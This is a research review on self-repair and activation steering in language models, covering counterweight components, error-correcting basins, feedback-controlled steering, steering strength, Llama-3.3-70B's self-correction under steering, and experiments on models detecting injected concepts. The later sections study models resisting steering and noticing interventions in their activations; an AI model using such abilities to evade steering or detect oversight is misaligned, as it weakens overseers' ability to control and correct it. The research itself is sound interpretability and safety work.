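Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair occurs because some components always counteract others, and an ablation removes what they were counteracting. Words like "backup" and "self-repair" suggest that a component switches on when another one fails, but on this account none does. Copy suppression and anti-erasure already fit this description, and they claim that it explains self-repair in general. To test this, they changed a neuron's signal in steps instead of deleting it.

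### Paired statements and core neurons

The task is to judge whether a factual statement is true. Ahmad and colleagues took about 1,200 true statements from a public dataset and paired each with a false one by substituting another answer of the same kind, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They scored each judgement by the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs.

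One or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, account for more than half of the true-or-false margin in each model. Llama has one, in layer 18, which promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". When the researchers set its activation to the value it takes on the partner statement, the margin summed over both statements fell from 7.78 to 3.67, a drop of 52.7%. The other three models have two each, and the drop was largest in Mistral, at 56.6%.

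To find components that might compensate, they then searched the weights for directions that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, in any language. Of the directions they chose, 81 come after the core and can therefore respond to it. Most are single neurons, and nearly all the rest are small parts of attention heads.

### Ablations as doses

Each pair gives a core neuron two natural activations, one for each statement. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ the partner's activation minus the current statement's own. If a researcher sets the neuron to a value v, the dose is

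λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

At λ = +1, the neuron has its normal activation. At 0, its activation is at the midpoint and gives no information about whether the statement is true. At −1, it has the partner's activation, so its signal is inverted.

Take an invented neuron with an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4.

| Value the researcher sets | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
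|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

Here, zero ablation flips the sign of the neuron's signal and increases its magnitude on the true statement, and doubles the signal on the false one, although it is supposed to remove the signal.

Mean ablation does better on average, because the mean over a balanced dataset is close to the typical midpoint. But it can be far off for a particular pair. If the dataset mean is 4, and the activation is 5 for the true statement and 4 for the false one, mean ablation gives the true statement a dose of −1, a complete inversion. The dose can be large when a pair's two activations are close together, and Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

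With resample ablation, the dose depends on which replacement the researcher draws. For a true statement, a replacement from another true statement keeps the dose near +1, so almost nothing changes, while one from a false statement puts it near −1. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the noise in earlier studies, because the experimenters were unknowingly giving a different dose each time, but they didn't reanalyse those studies to check.

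### A straight-line response

For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They did this by swapping its activation for the one it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the same dose, and recording how far the margin fell. A positive contribution E supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. They propose that

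E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core gives no information about the verdict, and γ is its coupling to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. One with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

Suppose a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model, it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1, and at −1 it contributes 1 + 3 = +4. Own and γ are the same throughout, and only the input from the core changes. A researcher who compared only the intact model with the ablated one would see the contribution switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it, and might mistakenly conclude that the ablation had activated a backup.

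The shape of the response can distinguish the two accounts. If a component switches on after damage, its response should stay flat until the core's signal has fallen far enough and then jump, whereas a counterweight should respond to even a small reduction in that signal.

### Evidence for the line

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to three doses, +1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. They then measured the contributions at two doses not used in the fits, +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's full range of response, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

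The strongest example in Qwen is a neuron in layer 27. Its fitted values are own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16, so the fitted line gives −2.95 in the intact model and −0.63 at full inversion. The measured averages were −2.87 and −0.50. The neuron never supported the right answer within the fitted range, but its opposition to it shrank by more than 80%.

The same components respond in the base models, before instruction tuning, so the coupling comes from pretraining. Its strength is also partly visible in the weights. For each direction, the researchers measured how closely the core's output lines up with the weights through which that direction reads the residual stream. This alignment had a rank correlation with the size of γ of between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, but it doesn't give the sign of γ, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about equally well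 with the direction's contribution in the intact model, so it may not be specific to the coupling.

The researchers ran the same test on the name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Ten later heads in the published circuit can respond to them. Seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, was by far the strongest, with γ = −0.89. Of the other three heads, two barely responded. The third, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it receives the core's signal largely through head 10.7. Its response became a straight line when the researchers inverted head 10.7 along with the core.

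### Is a dormant backup a counterweight?

This account is closer than it seems to that of Gong and colleagues, who describe the GPT-2 backups as dormant heads that ablation activates. In their small example, the backup contributes (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is gone. If we let q vary continuously and call it λ, the contribution is b − bλ, a straight line with own = b and γ = −b. A backup can therefore contribute nothing in the intact model and still be a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, which depends only on the slope.

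So the straight line doesn't show that every compensating component was opposing the right answer beforehand. It is evidence against a threshold, where a component responds only to large reductions in the core's signal. Gong and colleagues' results don't suggest a threshold either, since the backups' response grew as the team removed more of the name movers.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence by studying how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the network. They measured each head's effect on the name task by removing its normal output from the intact model, and again by inserting that output into a run on a prompt with unrelated names. Inserting the output of name mover 9.9 had an effect of 2.58 logits, but removing it had an effect of only 0.29. The difference between the two measurements is the interaction effect.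 For six heads with different roles, they gradually moved each head's output towards its value on the other prompt, and the interaction effect grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

They also found that the backup name movers don't all behave alike. The table shows how much each of five backups helped the right answer before and after they ablated the name movers.

| Backup head | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
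|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 | | changed by at most 0.02 |

Head 10.2 looks like a dormant backup, and head 11.2 looks like an opposing head that switches to support. Both were among the seven heads that followed Ahmad and colleagues' line. So "dormant backup" and "counterweight" can describe the same head in this circuit, and the evidence better supports the claim that its response is gradual.

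### Limits of the fixed-coupling account

The straight line is an approximation, since the responses bend a little. On the held-out doses, a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Those doses also lie between the fitted ones, so they test whether the response is smooth more than whether it is straight.

The line fails for most directions outside the fitted range. Only ten of the 68 coupled directions stayed on their lines past full inversion. For the Qwen neuron, the line predicts a contribution of +1.7 at a dose of −3 and +6.3 at −7. The measured values were about +3.1 and +4.4, so the response first steepened and then levelled off. This failure affects the most striking results, because many counterweights began to support the right answer only at these extreme doses. Conventional ablations sometimes reach such doses too.

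A reliable slope can also be very small. Llama's strongest counterweight has γ = −0.032, while the model's verdict margin averages 3.9 per statement. With the core inverted, also swapping this neuron reduced the margin on true statements only from 1.44 to 1.42. Swapping Gemma's strongest counterweight in the same test reduced it from 1.55 to 1.08. The count of 68 therefore shows that coupling is common among these directions, but not that they account for most of the compensation.

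The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays also may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions with readable labels. They studied one task and one answer token. They fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of pairs, so the fits don't show how much a component's response varies from prompt to prompt. That variation was Rushing and Nanda's main reason for doubting that self-repair has a single explanation.

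Normalisation played little part in this experiment, but Ahmad and colleagues accept that it matters when researchers delete components, so fixed coupling can't be the only cause of self-repair. They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that truly switch on in other settings.

### Planning an intervention around a counterweight

If compensation is gradual and stable, a safety engineer can measure it at low doses and allow for it. Suppose the core contributes 5λ to a verdict margin and the counterweight from the earlier example contributes 1 − 3λ. The total is

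5λ + 1 − 3λ = 1 + 2λ,

which is 3 in the intact model. An engineer who wants to bring the margin to zero but overlooks the counterweight would expect it to fall by 5 for each unit of dose, and would stop at λ = 0.4. The margin there is still 1.8. An engineer who had measured γ would know to go to λ = −0.5.

Alternatively, the engineer can hold the counterweight at its original value of −2 while changing the core. The margin is then 5λ − 2, which reaches zero at λ = 0.4. This allows a smaller change to the core, but the engineer has to find every important counterweight first. Testing core neurons separately can also underestimate the compensation. In the models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved the later components by more than the two separate changes did combined.

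A component that switched on at a threshold would be much harder to plan for, because tests at low doses would not reveal it. Even with a gradual response, extrapolating from low doses to very strong interventions isn't safe, as the Qwen neuron shows.

Engineers also can't infer from a component's label which way to push it. The Qwen neuron suppresses the word "false", yet in the intact model it pushes the model away from the correct verdict on both true and false statements. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a method that picks neurons by how well they track truth could select a counterweight and steer it the wrong way. They also suspect that counterweights explain why refusals sometimes partly return after researchers ablate a refusal direction, but they tested neither idea.

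## Steered activations that later layers pull back

Later layers can also weaken a signal that steering adds. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly undo each other's outputs, and they suggest that a steering vector may have to exceed this correction before it has much effect. They think this may be why researchers have had to amplify features to as much as ten times their highest normal value, but they didn't test the idea. Other researchers have taken a geometric approach, measuring how far they can push an activation before the output changes.

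### Plateaus and stable regions

Early evidence came from *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), which rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. There was no such plateau when the rotation started from random vectors instead of real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel cautioned that the explanation might be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unfamiliar activations.

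In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved gradually from the activation produced by one prompt to that produced by another. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped partway along, and then stayed close to that of the second. They called the stretches where the output barely changed stable regions. Between prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate, which they took to mean that both activations lay in the same region.

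Untrained models had no stable regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with more training and in larger models. The effect appeared in several model families but not in Gemma. It also seems to depend on starting from an activation the model could produce. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, from the same year, reports that activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features lacked the plateaus that surround real ones.

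### Basins around natural activations

In October 2026, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped such regions in Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They started from a natural activation x, meaning one that the model produces on ordinary text, and followed a circle through it:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

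Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to x. The path is at x when θ is 0°, points entirely along u at 90°, and reaches −x at 180°. Every point on it has the same length as x. The researchers passed each point through a block of one or more layers, f, to get an output η(θ) = f(γ(θ)), and measured two things:

- Norm growth is ‖η(θ)‖ / ‖γ(θ)‖, the length of the output divided by the length of the input.
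- Expansion is ‖dη/dθ‖, the distance the output moves for a small change in the angle.

If turning the input by 1° moves the output by 0.2 in one place and by 1 in another, the layers spread points out five times as much in the second place. Finlayson and colleagues use the term "attracting basin" for an area where the layers spread points out less than they do in the surrounding area.

Of the several kinds of synthetic activations tested, Gaussian ones were the hardest to tell apart from natural activations. They were drawn at random with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as natural activations. Natural activations usually grew modestly as they passed through a layer, while Gaussian ones often shrank. Because a layer only adds a vector to the residual stream, an activation can shrink only if that vector points partly against it, which rarely happens by chance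 in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The researchers drew a circle through two activations and followed it through several layers. They found a barrier of high expansion between two natural activations, with a basin on either side, whereas two synthetic activations generally shared one basin. Expansion through a single layer didn't distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones.

The table gives each measurement's AUC for telling natural from Gaussian activations, where 0.5 is again chance.

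| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm growth, best layer | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Norm growth, worst layer | 0.555 | 0.618 | 0.478 |
| Barrier between pairs | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |

The worst layers for norm growth were the first or last ones tested, so the pattern mainly describes the middle of the network.

Finlayson and colleagues also inserted synthetic activations into Llama and followed them through the remaining layers. The norm growth of the synthetic activations gradually approached that of natural ones. The researchers interpret this as the model moving the synthetic activations into more natural regions, mainly through its MLP blocks.

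### Steering from one basin to another

Weak steering may fade because a small push leaves the activation in its original basin, where later layers shrink the change. A larger push may carry the activation over the barrier into a new basin, where the same layers then keep it.

Finlayson and colleagues found such a pair of basins at many positions in Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses, along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Activations from compliant answers fell into one basin and those from refusals fell into the other. They then asked the model "Why is the sky blue?" and pushed the activation at the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens landed in the refusal basin without further steering.

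This shows that one strong push can be enough to steer refusal, though researchers usually apply a weaker push at every token. But the model's context also included the opening of its own refusal, so the result doesn't show that the basin held the later tokens in place. Refusal may also involve several directions, as a later section discusses.

In the language test, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese using the average activation on Chinese Wikipedia minus the average on English Wikipedia. English, Chinese and Greek activations each had their own basin, and the English basin was the largest.

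If steering works by moving activations between basins, the best strength should be the one that puts each activation at the bottom of the Chinese basin. Finlayson and colleagues chose each activation's strength by searching along the steering direction for the lowest expansion beyond the starting basin. They compared this method with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 English activations and with the best possible strength for each activation. The table gives the percentage of next tokens in each category when the model always picks the most likely token. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

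| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other languages | Web text: Chinese | Web text: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Chosen per activation | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best possible | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The paper's headline figures are a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens and a 4% increase in Chinese ones, relative to the tuned fixed strength on web text. In absolute terms, these gains are 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. On Wikipedia, they were only 0.6 and 1.0 points. Tuning the fixed strength helped much more than choosing a strength for each activation did. But the basins could be used to predict a better strength without any examples of successful steering, and the advantage was larger on text unlike the tuning data. The test covered only the next token, so it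 doesn't show whether a longer answer would drift back to English.

### Geometry and error correction

The basins and barriers were measured, but "error correction" is a hypothesis about them. Low expansion keeps nearby points relatively close together, which doesn't imply that a steered activation returns to where it would have been without steering. The synthetic activations can't show whether this happens either, because they have no original state to return to and can grow at a natural rate without being natural themselves.

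There is a theoretical reason to expect error correction. Language models seem to represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and each active feature slightly activates others. A network that computes with such features has to remove this interference while keeping the features. It should therefore respond more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push spread over several.

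Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models, including one from the Gemma family. They built directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and measured how far they had to push along each direction, or along a mixture of two, to get a set response. Let a and b be the two parts of a mixed push, each as a fraction of the push that would be enough in that direction alone. They fitted the equation

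aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. If p is larger, a mixture needs a bigger push than a single direction does. The median p was 2.3 for contrasting prompts and about 2 for random directions, as the hypothesis predicts. But at p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions needs only about 5% more push than either one alone.

The true difference may be larger, since these directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the features. They also acknowledge that weak steering could fade for other reasons. Plateaus could reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, or the layers might return any unusual activation to the range that ordinary text produces, without treating individual features differently.

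### Layers as time steps

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the problem with control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system at a target. Suppose a heater's power is proportional to the gap between the target temperature and the actual one. The room will settle below the target, because the heater would switch off at the target while the room kept losing heat. Engineers call the remaining gap a steady-state error. The paper treats each layer of the model as one time step, whereas the controllers for robot policies covered in a later section work over real time.

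The error e(k) is the average activation at layer k on examples with the desired trait, minus the average on examples without it. If u(k) is the steering at that layer, then

e(k+1) = A (e(k) − u(k)) + w.

The term A describes how the layer transforms a small difference in its input. The disturbance w arises because individual examples differ from the average. Nguyen and colleagues show that common steering methods amount to proportional control, where u(k) = Kₚ e(k).

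To see the problem, treat these quantities as single numbers, with A = 0.9, Kₚ = 0.5 and w = 0.1. The error at each layer is then 0.45 times the previous error plus 0.1. An error of 1 falls to 0.55 and then to 0.35, but it settles at about 0.18 instead of zero. The remedy is to add two terms:

u(k) = Kₚ e(k) + Kᵢ (e(0) + … + e(k−1)) + K_d (e(k) − e(k−1)).

The middle term, the integral term, adds up past errors. It grows as long as the error is positive, until the steering is strong enough to cancel w. The accumulated term can push the activation past the target, so the last term reduces the overshoot by responding to the latest change in the error.

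Nguyen and colleagues found that proportional steering left a persistent error in both a randomly initialised 150-layer model and a trained Qwen model. Adding an integral term brought the error close to zero after an overshoot, and adding a derivative term made the overshoot smaller. In a test on Llama 3 8B, 5.8% of outputs were toxic without steering, 1.2% with a proportional method and 0.7% with all three terms, although both steered figures had an uncertainty of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points.

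The theoretical guarantee holds only if the layers respond almost linearly to the steering, which is less plausible when the steering is strong. The disturbance must also settle from layer to layer, since the integral term can't fully cancel one that keeps changing. Finally, the integral term can cancel disturbances only along directions in which the layer passes changes on. A is zero along directions in which a layer fully cancels changes, as in Patrawala and colleagues' experiments, so steering before that layer can't cancel a disturbance that the layer adds along those directions.

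Nguyen and colleagues also require gains small enough that q + Mh < 1, where M is the largest factor by which any layer can multiply a difference, q is the largest such factor after proportional correction, and h is the integral gain. But their proof contains a sign error, and the condition isn't sufficient. Suppose each layer halves and reverses any push, so that A = −0.5, with a proportional gain of 1 and an integral gain of 0.1. Then q + Mh is only 0.05, but the accumulated correction grows by about 5% per layer, because the layers reverse it and so add to the error. The integral term may still work well in practice.

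The feedback also operates only while the researchers compute the steering vectors, using average errors on a training set. When the model answers a new prompt, an additive version applies those same vectors whatever the error on that prompt, so in that sense the steering is still open loop.

### The usable range of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain what happens as the steering strength α increases. They start with a simplified model that turns the steered activation directly into logits, with no layers in between. If p(z) is the original probability of token z, its steered probability is proportional to

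p(z) e^(αM(z)).

M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the token is in examples of the target concept than in the contrasting examples. Suppose we steer the next word after "I feel" towards joy, and M is 0 for "okay", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic".

| α | "okay" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
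| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

As steering gets stronger, the combined probability of the two joyful words rises steadily along an S-shaped curve. But the probability of "happy" peaks and then falls, as it does for most tokens in this model, because probability shifts to the few tokens with the highest M. Moderate steering therefore favours the concept while leaving some variety, but strong steering makes the model repeat a few words.

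The example also shows that weak steering can appear to do nothing even when no later layer opposes it. A model that always picks the most likely token would answer "okay" until α reached 2.25, even though the probabilities would already be changing. So unchanged text under weak steering isn't evidence of error correction. The plateau experiments are better evidence because they measured changes in activations or probabilities instead of the chosen word.

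In real transformers, later layers can oppose steering only up to a point. Each layer normalises its input, so the amount it can add to the residual stream is bounded, while the steering term αv can grow without limit. Patrawala and colleagues found that correction begins to weaken once the previous layer's output is more than doubled. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that at extreme strengths the steering vector outweighs everything else in the stream, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

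They tested the theory on eleven language models and twelve concepts, such as joy and evil. As steering strength increased, the concept usually appeared more often, following an S-shaped curve, although in some cases the output became mostly punctuation. Steering in either direction also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. According to the theory, this damage is proportional to the square of the steering strength α when α is small, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the damage.

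Other experiments have found the same trade-off. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), most personality traits peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. A few traits related to style and formatting benefited from stronger steering. The decline in most traits is compatible with the S-shaped curve, which tracks words associated with the concept, because a stream of such words may no longer express a personality. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports coherent answers for strengths (α) between −0.4 and 0.4 and gibberish beyond that. These limits don't carry over to other experiments, because the effect of α depends on the length of the steering vector and on where researchers add it.

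Strong steering may also reduce coherence by producing off-distribution activations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes this effect in its analysis, but it assumes, without deriving, that reliability falls as activations move away from ordinary ones.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the steering strength at which the output starts to degenerate, then choosing a lower strength that expresses the concept as much as possible with an acceptable loss of quality. The best strength varies between prompts, so a fixed one will be too weak for some and too strong for others. This fits the gains Finlayson and colleagues got by choosing the strength for each activation.

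## Llama-3.3-70B returning to the question while being steered

A language model can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Meta's Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics while it answered everyday questions. The model usually drifted off topic, but occasionally it wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and went back to the question with the steering still on. They call this endogenous steering resistance, because the recovery comes from the model itself. It takes many tokens and is visible in the text, unlike the passive correction that Finlayson and colleagues propose, in which later layers may pull a steered activation back within one forward pass.

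### The experiment

The researchers used 38 questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each answer, they picked a random sparse autoencoder feature and added its direction to the residual stream at every generated token. They left out features that were already active in ordinary answers to the question. They also left out the more abstract features, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal, so the test favoured distractions that are easy to spot.

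Features differ in how strongly they affect the output, so each one needed its own steering strength. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for answering the question and avoiding the steered topic. For each feature, the researchers looked for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30. Without steering, the models they tested averaged between 88 and 92.

The judge also split each answer into attempts, starting a new one only where the model explicitly began again. An answer counted as a successful recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

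In one case, Llama was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for lists of human body positions. It began by explaining that the method depends on the position of the body. It told the user to stand with both feet together, lean forward and count each "zap" they felt, and then moved on to a sitting position. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", said that these methods were not real, and gave a proper explanation that started with counting the possible outcomes. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. Some distraction remained, since the second attempt mentioned Snell's law, a rule about how light bends.

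### How often the model recovered

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts worked. The four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each recovered successfully in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers. Llama-3.3-70B also recovered in 3.6% of answers when steered with vectors built from the titles of random Wikipedia articles, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoder features.

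At a rate of 3.8%, the model rarely overcomes steering in this way, but the figure probably understates how often it recovers. Some answers never went off topic, so there was nothing to recover from. If those made up 30% of the total, the model recovered in about 5.4% of the rest. The rate also excludes answers that drifted back to the question without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for these unspoken recoveries, but its scores were far too high. Answers that it rated 8 or more out of 10 got an average of 3.3 from a human. It is still unknown how common unspoken recovery is.

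Recovery was most frequent at intermediate strengths. In a test that applied the same strength to every feature, at ten different levels, the rate of successful recovery peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the calibrated average. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover. The peak was below the 3.8% measured with strengths calibrated for each feature, because a single strength is too weak for some features and too strong for others. Each level had only about 226 answers, so 1.0% is about two answers, and the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

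A prompt had a much larger effect. When told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers and recovered successfully in 14.8%. The instruction made the model restart more often, but still only about half of the restarts worked.

Training had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented answers that go off topic and then correct themselves, training it only on the correction in each answer. They report that its rate of successful recovery rose from 0.4% to 18.3%, well above the 70B model's rate without a special prompt. Again, the model restarted more often, but about the same share of restarts succeeded.

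So a model doesn't need 70 billion parameters to restart, and the original comparison is weak evidence that size matters. It covers five models from two families that also differ in architecture and training. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33, about 41% of the way through the network, because recovery was clearer there than at the layer where the autoencoder was trained. They steered three of the smaller models at around 60%, which leaves proportionally fewer layers to respond. Depth can't fully explain the difference, because the largest Gemma model was steered at 48% and still rarely recovered. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* cites Llama's recovery to support its forecast that steering will fail on larger models.

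### Reading its own off-topic text

Llama could have restarted because something inside it detected the steering, or because it read what it had just written and saw that it was obviously wrong. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the opening of a steered, off-topic answer as if it were the start of the copy's own answer, then let it continue freely.

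It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of its corrections improved the answer. With steering on and the same questions, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its corrections worked. (This is lower than the 7.4% above because the comparison left out questions on which the model had corrected itself early.)

Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even without steering. Steering makes corrections worse and may make them rarer. The restart shows that the model can track whether its text answers the question, but not that it monitors its own activations. It also doesn't show an intention to resist, even when the model writes "Wait, I made a mistake!", because the unsteered copy corrects itself too.

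What happens after the restart is harder to explain. The steering continues, yet the model often stays on topic for the rest of the answer. The corrected text might be enough to keep it there, because each new token depends on the text before it. The researchers tested this with 447 recoveries, using a simpler relevance score that isn't comparable with the earlier ones:

| Text scored, with steering on throughout | Average score |
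|---|---|
| Answer with no text supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of a supplied on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| Model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The supplied passage came from an unsteered answer and was as long as the model's own corrected text. It raised the score by 21.8 points, compared with 45.8 for the model's natural recoveries, so recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement.

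The other half might come from internal mechanisms that counteract the steering, but simpler explanations are possible. A passage that explicitly rejects the earlier answer may keep the model on topic better than an ordinary one does. Selection may also inflate the gap, because the researchers chose these 447 cases because the model had recovered, while the continuations of the supplied passages could turn out well or badly.

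### Removing 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features involved in the recovery. They shuffled unsteered answers among the questions and found 26 features whose activation differed between matched and mismatched pairs. They removed these features from the model during steering and, as a control, removed random sets of 26 features with similar activity.

| | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
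|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 chosen features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |

First attempts scored about the same in all three conditions, so the chosen features did not affect how distracting the steering was. Removing these features prevented about a quarter of the recoveries, or roughly 50 in nearly 4,900 answers.

It isn't clear what these features do. Only about half are clearly more active on mismatched answers, and some are more active on matched ones. The researchers tested 20 new questions after removing the 18 features that lean towards mismatched answers, the eight that lean the other way, or all 26. Recovery fell from 5.0% to 3.3% without the 18, to 2.9% without the eight, and to 3.8% without all 26. If the features were simply detectors of off-topic text, removing the eight should not have reduced recovery. However,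 each figure comes from about 240 answers, so the differences could be due to chance.

Some of the features' labels refer to hesitation, dismay at a mistake or a need to correct something. Removing these features might make the model less likely to write the kind of phrase the judge looks for, such as "wait, that's not right", without changing whether it detects the problem.

In 146 recoveries, the 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in answers that needed no correction. Their activity began to fall before the model wrote its restart. The researchers found the features using unsteered text, so the features may be responding to an answer that doesn't fit its question rather than to the steering itself.

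### Noticing an injected concept

Other experiments test directly whether a model can detect a change to its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a random word, such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly. Requiring the report first rules out answers in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

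Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Some failures resembled Llama's restarts. In one, Claude denied noticing anything, then wrote that its state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", called that odd, and correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. Lindsey counted this as a failure because Claude had written the word before reporting the thought.

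The result also depended on telling the model about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept. McKenzie and colleagues didn't warn Llama about steering in their main experiment, so it had less reason to check for it.

Llama-3.3-70B seems to carry some information about injections. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered the model only while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, and stopped before asking about an injection. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Steering barely changed its probability of answering "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%, but raised it from 0.8% to 39.9% when they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. The signal was much stronger in the middle layers and faded in the last few. In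 a smaller test on Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy was 75.2% without the document and 37.9% with it, where 50% is chance. Internal detection could therefore contribute to Llama's restarts, though the off-topic text is enough to explain them.

Models may detect something quite general. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two much larger open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, with no false alarms. But they often named the wrong concept, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". At many layers, the steered models were just as likely to say that a different model had an injection, which suggests a bias towards "yes" in this kind of conversation. At some layers, however, the effect was larger for questions about the model itself.

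In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injection. Even when given a separate option for prompt manipulation, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual without representing that someone changed their activations.

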